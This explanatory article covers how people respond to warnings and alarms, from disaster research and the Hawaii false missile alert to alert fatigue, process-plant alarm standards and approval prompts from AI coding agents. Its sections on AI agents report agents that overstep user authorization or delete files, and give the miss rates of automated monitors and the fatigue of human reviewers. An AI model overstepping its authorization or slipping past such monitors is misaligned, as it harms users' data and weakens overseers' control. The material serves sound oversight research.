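# How human operators understand warnings and escalations: wording, alarm design and messages from AI systems

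## From hearing an alarm to acting on it

Alarms and warnings direct a person's attention to a fault or danger in time to act on it. Control rooms, cockpits and hospital wards depend on them because nobody can watch every pump, engine or patient at once. Research on how people respond developed in separate fields. Sociologists began to study communities facing disasters in the 1950s. Ergonomics researchers, who study how people and equipment fit together, built up a second literature on labels, signs and sounds from about the 1980s. AI systems that work by themselves for long stretches now put office workers in much the same position as control-room staff. They receive a message while they are busy with something else and have to decide what to do about it.

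The operator is the person who receives the message and has to make that decision, such as a pilot, a nurse or an engineer with a laptop. An alarm is only a signal, usually a sound or light, that something needs attention. A warning is a message that describes the danger and, if it is complete, what to do about it. US authorities call the warnings they send to the public "alerts". An escalation passes a problem or decision to someone with more authority, and can come from a junior colleague or an AI system. A false alarm is one that goes off when nothing needs attention, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. A fire that sets off no detector is a miss.

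An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by issuing commands itself. Suppose a company has set one to clean up its cloud storage, and a volume (virtual disk) that it is about to delete may hold the only copy of the customers' backups. The agent stops and sends the engineer on duty the message "Potential issue detected. Continue?" The engineer cannot tell from this what the issue is, which volume it concerns, or whether "continue" means deleting the volume or skipping it and carrying on with the rest.

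Nor can the engineer tell what kind of reply the agent needs. An agent in this position might be sending any of four messages:

- A request for approval. The agent has a particular action ready, deleting the volume, and needs a yes or a no before it goes ahead.
- A question. The agent lacks a fact, such as whether another copy of the backups exists, and can carry on by itself once it has the answer.
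- A report of a problem. The agent has left the volume alone and wants someone to know why. It may need no reply at all.
- A request that a human take over. The agent has stopped, and the engineer now has to do the work.

A report and a request to take over differ most when the engineer is away, because an unanswered report may do no harm, but an unanswered request leaves a half-finished job with nobody in charge of it.

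### The stages in between

Delivering a message is easier than getting someone to act on it. The person has to notice it, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them, decide what to do, and do it. A message can fail at any of these steps, and the failures look similar to an observer.

Most of that list comes from disaster research. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and set out what researchers now call the Warning Response Model. The first stage is hearing the warning. People may be out of range of the siren, or so used to the television that they no longer listen to it. The second is understanding, which they define as the sense a person attaches to the message, right or wrong. One household pictures a flood as a wall of water and another as ankle-deep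 runoff; some people take a 50% probability as certainty and others as unlikely. People next judge whether the warning is real and accurate, and then whether it concerns them and their families, a stage called personalizing. They then decide what to do, but they may not act on that decision. A family can resolve to leave and then stay behind to look for a missing pet.

As they go through these stages, people also check with others before they act. This is one reason why there is almost always a gap between an alert and a protective action, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018). Mileti and Sorensen acknowledge that people may go through the stages in a different order or skip some, and that they typically repeat the process with each new piece of information.

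The studies that Mileti and Sorensen reviewed offer some evidence for the sequence, finding that people are more likely to believe a warning they clearly understand, and more likely to act on one they understand, believe and take personally. The evidence is weakest on hearing, which few researchers had studied, and most findings there rested on simple statistics from single disasters. Researchers still measure the stages separately. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) describes an experiment in which 973 New Yorkers each received one of three versions of an alert about one of five hazards. Complete messages did better on understanding and belief, but the versions did not differ on personalizing or deciding. So a gain at one stage does not necessarily lead to a gain at the next, though participants may just have found it hard to feel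 threatened by a hypothetical hazard such as a chemical release.

Ergonomics researchers developed a similar sequence for product labels, signs and workplace hazards. Their communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, starts with the message's source and the channel that carries it. In Mayhorn and Wogalter's version, set out in *Preface to the Special Issue*, the receiver's attention first switches to the warning and then has to stay there. Comprehension and memory come next, followed by beliefs and attitudes, motivation and finally behavior. The surroundings and the receiver's own traits also affect the outcome. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reproduced an earlier diagram with a single stage for attention. Splitting that stage was sensible, because a flashing banner can make people look up without holding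 their attention long enough for them to read the second line.

| Step | Warning Response Model | C-HIP |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hearing | Attention switch, attention maintenance |
| Understanding | Understanding | Comprehension and memory |
| Believing | Believing | Beliefs and attitudes |
| Seeing that it applies to oneself | Personalizing | No separate stage |
| Deciding | Deciding | Motivation |
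| Acting | Responding | Behavior |
| Checking with others | Confirming, throughout | No separate stage |

The rows do not match exactly, and the largest mismatch is over what counts as understanding. Wogalter and colleagues judge comprehension against the meaning the designer intended, so by their definition someone who mistakes a drill for an attack has failed to comprehend. For Mileti and Sorensen, the same person has understood the message, but wrongly, and will go on to believe it and act on it. Their odd-sounding usage is important for operators because people who have misread a warning usually don't feel confused, so they have no reason to stop and ask.

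C-HIP is more useful for finding the fault in a particular message. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) treats every stage as a point where processing can stop, which gives a designer a list of places to check. C-HIP also includes the source and channel in the chain, whereas Mileti and Sorensen treat them as outside influences. At least in its simple form, it has no step for confirming that the warning is real, such as phoning a colleague.

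### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The mistake began two minutes earlier with a smaller warning to the agency's staff.

At 8:05 a.m., during the change to the day shift, the midnight supervisor started a drill by phoning the day officers and pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters. The preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, describe the recording that the supervisor played, and are reposted in All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018). The recording contained the correct drill language, "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE", but also the text of a live missile alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Three officers heard it over a speakerphone,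 according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, and the officer at the terminal that sends public alerts believed it was real. The day supervisor, who had misunderstood the plan for the drill, was not in the room.

The FCC's timeline then runs as follows:

- 8:07. The officer chooses the live alert from a drop-down menu and clicks "yes" at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" Phones and televisions show "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."
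- 8:09. The agency tells the governor that the alert is false.
- 8:12. The agency cancels the alert. This stops further transmission but sends no correction to anyone who already has the message.
- 8:20. The first public correction appears on social media, 13 minutes after the alert.
- 8:45. A correction goes out through the alert system itself, 38 minutes after the alert.

Oliveira (2018), who investigated the alert for the state, reports in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that it was sent a minute earlier, at 8:06. Oliveira also attributes much of the delay in retracting it to two problems: the agency had no prepared message for retracting a false alert, and it wrongly believed that it had to consult FEMA before sending one.

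The officer's trouble seems to have started at the noticing stage. In a written statement, he said that he heard "this is not a drill" but did not hear "exercise". Oliveira found that everyone else on the shift clearly heard "exercise" at the beginning and end of the message. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘Button pusher’ feels ‘pretty guilty, devastated’ over false missile alert* reports the officer's later explanation that someone had picked up a phone receiver and interrupted the loudspeaker. If he is wrong about that interruption, the fault was not in the channel, and he heard the middle of the message but failed to notice "exercise" at either end.

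Either way, what remained of the message could only mean an attack, and little in the room contradicted it. A colleague announced that the siren step was complete, as would happen in a real attack. The officer told the newspaper that the office was chaotic and felt different from a drill, and that he was "100 percent sure". He could easily see that the message applied to him, because sending the alert was his job. He also decided quickly, because warning officers are trained to "minimize the time" they spend on the checklist.

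There are reasons to be careful with the officer's account. State officials at first said that he pushed the wrong button or picked the wrong menu item, which would mean he knew it was a drill and slipped at the last step. He did not give the FCC an interview (he says he was on sick leave when its investigators came), and James Wiley, who presented the preliminary findings, said the FCC was therefore "not in a position to fully evaluate the credibility" of his belief in a real threat. MPR News (2018) reported that Wiley also said the officer had correctly recalled the words "This is not a drill". That is consistent with his account, but someone who knew it was a drill could also have remembered such an odd phrase. According to Oliveira's report, the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, though he calls the state's portrayal of him false.

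Accounts of the recording also differ. The FCC says it departed from the agency's script, but Oliveira told Yoshioka (2018) of Hawaii Public Radio that it was the protocol staff had practiced 26 times. If Oliveira is right, the other officers may have stayed calm partly because they had learned to disregard "this is not a drill", and the phrase would have been of little use to them in a real attack.

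The confirmation prompt could not have caught either error. An officer who believed the missile was real would click "yes", and so would one who meant to send the test, because "this Alert" fits both. Oliveira recommended a prompt that names the action: "Are you sure you want to send a Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". The FCC's final report also recommended a prompt with specific language, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. Such a prompt would help an officer who selected the wrong alert by accident, but it takes a second person to catch the error of an officer who sincerely believes the threat is real. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the Senate on the FCC's behalf that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, since only one employee was mistaken.

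The FCC advised against using "this is not a drill" in drills and recommended keeping the language of real emergencies clearly distinct from that of tests, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*. KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) notes that the FCC linked the phrase to the warning of the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor. Oliveira wanted drills to keep the repeated "exercise" at the start and end of the message and to replace "this is not a drill" with "this is a drill". The replacement is an improvement, but it differs from the live wording only by the word "not", which listeners could miss if the loudspeaker cuts out.

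The public went through the same stages even though the message gave them almost no reason to doubt it. It named the hazard, told people to take shelter and said it was not a drill. Many people then tried to confirm it. Callers overwhelmed the agency's small staff, and many calls to 911 did not connect. In 1990, Mileti and Sorensen had named this search for confirmation as the main reason telephone lines jam after a warning.

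It is less clear whether the episode made people less ready to believe the next alert. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) told Congress for the FCC that this "cry of 'wolf'" had damaged the credibility of alerts, but she gave no measurements. Mileti and Sorensen thought this worry was legitimate in some cases but unproven for warnings in general.

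## Deciding when to interrupt a person

An alarm system needs a rule for how much evidence of trouble justifies disturbing someone. A bedside heart monitor, for example, sounds an alarm when the patient's heart rate passes a set threshold. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes intensive care units where the hospital had lowered the upper threshold from the manufacturer's 150 beats a minute to 130. The lower threshold alerts nurses sooner when a heart is starting to race dangerously, but it also alerts them to more patients who are only restless or in pain. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, raising it does the reverse, and only a better detector can reduce both.

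The same trade arises when software judges the actions of an AI agent. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, built a classifier that checks the agent's actions in place of a person. It works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that errs toward blocking. It flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of those that go dangerously beyond what the user authorized. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. (The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so 17% means about nine of them.)

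### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Whether such error rates are tolerable depends on the base rate, which is how common real danger is. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous actions raises 9 true alarms. If it also flags 5% of the 9,990 safe ones, it raises about 500 false alarms. An engineer who opens one of these alarms has a 1.8% chance of finding a real problem. This percentage, the share of alarms that are real, is called the positive predictive value.

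| Dangerous actions caught | Safe actions flagged | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |

Catching every dangerous action would barely improve the figure, because the safe actions outnumber the dangerous ones by 999 to 1. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth helps far more, though 85% of the alarms are still false. (The false-alarm rate here is the share of safe actions that the detector flags. Weather researchers usually count the share of warnings that no event follows, and by that measure the detector in the first row scores 98%.)

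With the same 10,000 actions, the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage classifier would raise about 850 false alarms a day on its own. The full classifier would raise about 40, but it would let through roughly one more dangerous action a day.

OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work freely. Each of the other 720 would once have interrupted the user. Instead, a second AI model reviewed them and approved 713. It refused seven, and after four of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, leaving three for a person to decide. The snapshot is only illustrative, and nobody reports how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The reviewer caught 90.3%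 of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

### What an interruption costs

A threshold should also depend on what the two kinds of error cost. Let C be the cost of a needless interruption, L the loss from a miss, and p the probability that the action is harmful. Staying silent costs pL on average. Interrupting costs (1 − p)C on average, because the interruption is wasted only when the action is harmless. Interrupting is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

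p > C / (C + L).

If a needless interruption costs $10 (six minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour) and losing the customers' backups costs $50,000, the threshold for asking is a 10/50,010 chance of that loss, or about 1 in 5,000. If the storage agent estimates even a 1% chance that the volume holds the only copy, deleting it carries an expected loss of $500, compared with about $10 for asking, so the agent should ask.

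If the agents applied the same rule to everything else they do, they would ask more questions than the engineer could answer. If each of the 10 dangerous actions would cost $50,000, an average action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that much harm, which is five times the threshold. Without a detector to tell dangerous actions from safe ones, the agents would have to ask about all 10,000. At six minutes each, the engineer would need 1,000 hours to answer one day's questions.

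Even with a detector, the rule favors accepting many false alarms. Suppose that everything Anthropic's classifier flagged went to a person. Using only the first stage, rather than the full classifier, would prevent about one more dangerous action a day, saving about $52,000, while the roughly 800 extra false alarms would cost about $8,000. By this arithmetic, the engineer should accept 850 false alarms a day.

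Treating each interruption as a separate event can underestimate the harm of a false alarm, which takes six minutes of the engineer's time and may also make the engineer a little less careful with the next alarm. Suppose real alarms worth a total of $450,000 are still to come that day, and each false alarm lowers the engineer's chance of catching them by a tenth of a percentage point. A false alarm then costs an expected $450 in addition to the $10 of lost time, and the probability threshold for interrupting rises from 0.02% to about 0.9%.

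*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) works out a fuller version for weather warnings, starting from Aesop's fable. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour at $10 each lose $60, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs $600. The villagers lose the $60 whether or not there is a wolf, so the threshold in this version is C/L, the cost of responding divided by the loss it prevents, or 10%. A boy who followed it could be wrong nine times in ten and his warnings would still be justified. The villagers in the fable stopped responding when about two-thirds of his cries had been false.

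Roulston and Smith then assume that fewer people respond when the forecaster warns more readily. In their simplest case, if the forecaster warns whenever the probability is at least t, a share t of the public responds. If all probabilities are equally common, those warnings cover a share 1 − t² of the expected losses, so the public avoids a share t(1 − t²). When responding costs almost nothing, the best threshold is the value of t that maximizes this share, 1/√3, or about 58%. The standard rule would put the threshold near zero. At the time, the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

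When the public is only mildly intolerant of false alarms and C/L is 0.01, the best warning threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts the average cost by more than half. The advantage shrinks to under 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant, because they then ignore nearly every warning the forecaster can honestly give. An engineer whose agents are almost always safe is in a worryingly similar position. Roulston and Smith chose their response curves for convenience and acknowledged that the real relationship was poorly understood.

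### How false alarms change behavior

Laboratory researchers have looked for that relationship by giving people unreliable alarms. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent. An engineer complies with the storage agent by checking the volume every time it sends a message, and relies on it by going to lunch because no message has come. False alarms ought to reduce compliance, and misses reliance.

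Compliance falls as alarms become less reliable. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, found that most people answered about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. This policy works poorly for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones, because answering a random quarter of the alarms catches only a quarter of the real problems. An engineer who followed it with the 509 daily messages would open about nine and probably find nothing wrong in any of them.

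Compliance and reliance do not seem to be fully independent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students keep a cursor on target while an automated aid monitored a second display for faults. An aid that missed faults affected only reliance. An aid that raised false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. This may be because people who have stopped believing an alarm start checking the display themselves, even when the alarm is quiet.

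Ignoring a bad alarm can also be sensible. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots performed a task like flying while a cockpit display warned them of conflicting traffic. As the display became more prone to false alerts, the pilots complied with it less but did better at the flying task, presumably because they had moved their attention to where it was more useful.

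"Alert fatigue" covers both this kind of sensible discounting and ordinary weariness. The term means the decline in care and response that follows too many alarms or prompts, and some sources call it alarm fatigue or approval fatigue. The two causes call for different remedies. Somebody who discounts alarms because they are usually wrong needs a better detector, whereas somebody who is worn out needs fewer of them, even if every one is true. (Attention to a signal also fades with sheer repetition, a separate process called habituation.)

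Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days in March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Trained nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. A patient brushing their teeth can set one off. Even correct alarms often needed no action. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

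These figures measure what the nurses heard, not how they responded. Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010, when a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators blamed alarm fatigue. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which nurses ignored alarms or wrongly turned them off. A single death can't show how much each false alarm contributed, but the laboratory results make the investigators' explanation believable.

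### The "cry wolf" debate

Researchers disagree about how much false alarms weaken people's response to true ones outside the laboratory. According to *Crying Wolf*, a skeptical article from the Australian research center Bushfire CRC, people had come to take this "cry wolf" effect, or warning fatigue, for granted two decades after Mileti and Sorensen called it unproven. In 2010, for instance, the US National Weather Service was trying to reduce its false alarms because it expected them to make communities complacent.

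The best-known evidence for the effect comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States where rates of false tornado warnings differ widely, allowing for other differences between the storms and the places they struck. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people than expected and injured between 14% and 32% more. The result is hard to dismiss because it concerns deaths, the outcome that matters most. But casualty records do not show what people did on hearing a warning, and the areas with more false alarms may have differed in ways the analysis missed.

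Air traffic controllers seem to behave differently. *False alerts in the ATC conflict alert system* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to study 497 alerts about aircraft coming too close together at five US facilities. Many of the alerts were false, but the researchers found no sign that false alerts made controllers ignore the true ones or respond to them late. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert went off.

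The difference probably arises because controllers can see the traffic for themselves. Checking a false alert takes only a glance at the radar, and a true one usually confirms something they already know. A family in a tornado's path has much less information, and sheltering unnecessarily takes more time and effort than checking a radar screen.

It also matters whether people learn why an alarm was false. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, Mackie (2023) says that a single false alarm usually does not reduce the response to the next warning if the public understands what happened. Repeated false alarms do more harm, and warnings become less effective over time for hazards that produce a high share of them. By this account, the Hawaii missile alert should have done less lasting damage than officials feared, because they explained it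 at length. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a recent study of the effect of false alarms, says cautiously in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that a lot of research "hints toward" people becoming more reluctant to respond.

Like a controller, an engineer supervising AI agents can check whether an alarm is true. But looking up what a storage volume contains takes minutes, and requests can arrive at a rate closer to what a nurse faces on a hospital ward.

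### Approval prompts from AI agents

Most agents ask for approval as they work. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 sent these requests, known as approval prompts. One instruction to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts.

When people tire of the prompts, some switch them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026. They concluded that failures in the user's review of the agent's requests contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, so no one reviewed the requests. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command whose effect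 was hard to work out. Among the reports that revealed whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved some permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to the hundreds of prompts that reviewers would otherwise have had to answer in a session. That is reasonable, but the reports cannot show how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about prompts that worked. Errors by the AI model contributed to 168 of the reports, and weak safeguards in the software around it contributed to 218, so the reviewer was not the main cause.

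People who leave the prompts on rarely refuse them. Anthropic's earlier account reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The acceptance rate alone does not prove this, because an engineer who read every request with perfect care in the base-rate example above would still approve 98% of them. Nor does the rate show that users trust the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

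A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who stops it. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

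This is the closest we have to a measurement of how fatigue builds in people supervising agents, but there are reasons for caution. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so engineers guarding their own customers' backups might do much better. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. Those who had answered 50 prompts by then may have included more people who click through prompts quickly, in which case part of the drop reflects who they were rather than how tired they had become. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default in its product, though it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

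### Rules written in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by setting rules beforehand, such as one that the agent may never delete anything. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group had to approve or refuse each action. A second group saw only 10 actions picked out by an AI model, including all seven that went beyond the request. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

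The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they also made protection worse. People who judged every action blocked 60% of the overreach, while people with rules blocked 40%. The main reason is that the people with rules had decided very little in advance, since 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who judged every action. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules.

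Why they approved more is unclear. Anyone who had written "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people who did get prompts may have been more permissive. That cannot fully explain the difference, since the group also blocked less overall. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel that the risk was already under control, though Yan's data are not enough to tell.

The results from the group with the AI filter fit a simple theory of alert fatigue just as poorly. Seven of the group's 10 prompts should have been refused, compared with seven of 18 for the people who saw every action, so its alarms had a much higher positive predictive value. Yet it blocked only 54% of the overreach, slightly less than the other group. The simulated day had 18 actions and took about two minutes to supervise, which is probably too short for anyone to tire or to learn how good the prompts are. Still,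 the result suggests that sending fewer and better prompts does not by itself make people read them more critically.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

Over a longer day, the number of prompts may matter more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. Each request beyond that lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Turan tested the simulated reviewer on 125 agent actions that an AI model had scored for risk, and varied the share that went to the reviewer.

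The safest setting always sent the reviewer only some of the actions. With a capacity of 25 requests, the best setting sent 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when all actions were sent. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when all were sent. Sending fewer actions than the best setting lets too many dangerous ones run without a check, while sending more leaves the reviewer too tired to notice them.

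Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. The percentages also shouldn't be applied to a real workplace, because Turan chose hard cases and labeled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or blocking. An escalation rate of 64% or 72% is close to that share. Where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the best rate would be far lower. The imaginary reviewer also starts out making no mistakes, whereas about five in six of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through even early on.

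Anthropic's measured rates can replace the assumed curve in the example of the 10,000 actions. Suppose the engineer stops 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% after that. With the sensitive detector, which sends 9 true alarms and 500 false ones, the engineer stops about one dangerous action every two days. With a stricter threshold that finds only 7 of the 10 dangerous actions but raises just 50 false alarms, the engineer stops about one a day. As Turan predicted, the company is safer even though the detector misses more dangerous actions.

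Nine dangerous actions a day still go ahead, which is a poor result. Having an automated reviewer check actions before the engineer does would help, and so would reducing the loss L. If the company kept deleted volumes for a month, a wrong deletion might cost $200 in staff time instead of $50,000, and the threshold for interrupting would rise from 0.02% to about 5%. Zhong and colleagues applied this principle in a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them, usually in a single review at the end. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer decisions from the user than ordinary prompts did, and the agents succeeded just as often. Discarding changes cannot undo the leak of a password, so the file system still interrupts the user before an agent reads a sensitive file.

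## Ranking alarms and handling many at once

A rule for when to interrupt someone treats each alarm separately, but alarms often arrive together. When a refinery pump fails, the equipment downstream runs short of liquid, and each affected machine sets off its own alarms. Engineers in process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, have dealt with this for decades and now work mainly from three documents. The International Society of Automation issued its standard, ISA 18.2, in 2009 and updated it as ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The International Electrotechnical Commission adopted a version of it as IEC 62682, now in its second edition as IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The third document is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, which engineers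 know as EEMUA 191.

### What deserves an alarm

Process engineers define an alarm more narrowly than most people do. It has to indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021) compiled this definition from ISA and EEMUA documents. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A message that a pump has started on schedule is not an alarm because the operator has nothing to do. EEMUA classes such notices separately, under headings such as "events" and "prompts".

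The time an operator needs to respond determines where to set the alarm. Suppose a tank overflows at 100%, its level can rise by one percentage point a minute, and an operator needs 12 minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and close a valve by hand. The alarm then has to sound at 88% or lower. An alarm at 95% would be accurate but would leave the operator only five minutes. If the level could rise by 10 points a minute, no setting would give the operator 12 minutes, and the plant would need a valve that closes automatically.

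An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence would be and how long the operator has to prevent it. A plant might use a grid like this one, with its own cut-offs:

| If nobody acts | Under 5 minutes left | 5 to 30 minutes left | Over 30 minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or major leak | High | High | Medium |
| Damaged equipment | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor loss of product | Medium | Low | Low |

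Even a high-priority alarm is a weak defense against the worst outcomes. According to HSE's *Control systems*, the regulator usually assumes that an operator of a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, this might fall to one in 100.

Applied to the cloud-storage agent, the grid gives a slightly surprising answer. Losing the customers' only backups would be very serious, but an agent that stops and waits has removed the deadline, so its request can sit below a less serious one that is due in five minutes. If the company's system automatically erases marked volumes at 6 p.m., the same request becomes urgent during the afternoon. (The grid also assumes that the problem is real. An agent often has only a suspicion, so its probability should count too.)

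### How many alarms a person can handle

IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, collected the main numerical targets:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in 10 minutes, stable plant | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
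| Alarms active for a long period, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA, IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | No figure |

These figures are based on the 2016 ISA standard and EEMUA's 2013 edition. EEMUA and IEC have issued new editions since the Centre compiled the figures, so a plant that has to comply should check them against those editions. The documents differed little on alarm rates. IChemE (2021) lists one alarm in 10 minutes as acceptable under IEC's standard, whereas EEMUA asked for fewer than one.

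The average is based on the roughly 10 minutes an operator takes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading start to recover. One alarm every 10 minutes comes to 144 a day. The 509 daily alarms in the earlier example of a company's AI agents would average 3.5 every 10 minutes, which is poor by this standard. But the target is meant for large plants with central control rooms, and the Centre advises other industries to adjust it. An engineer who can check a storage volume in 20 seconds could reasonably accept more alarms.

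An average can also hide the worst periods, because a day's 144 alarms might all arrive within an hour. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The usual definition is that a flood starts when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful.

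Many plants have had far more alarms than the targets allow. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998, operators dealt with 300 to 400 alarms a day. An earlier incident there produced 8,500 alarms, or 12 a minute, according to a briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas group that works on human performance. In poor systems, peaks above 250 alarms in 10 minutes are common, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering.

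Alarm priorities also drift upward. Hills, in a dissertation on alarm floods at two companies, found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard share, which would be more than a quarter of all alarms. This is understandable because an engineer who marks an alarm "low" may have to defend that choice after an accident, while the operator is the one who has to deal with an extra "high" alarm.

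### The Milford Haven explosion

The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had both problems on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to bring one unit back under control. An outlet valve on one of the unit's vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could leave only through the pressure-relief system, which led to a flare for burning off waste gas. The liquid overfilled a drum on the way to the flare, and a corroded pipe broke under the load. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

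HSE's investigators found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Of the plant's 2,040 alarms, 87% had high priority. If the same was true of those 275, about 240 were high priority, and the operators could not use the priority label to choose between them.

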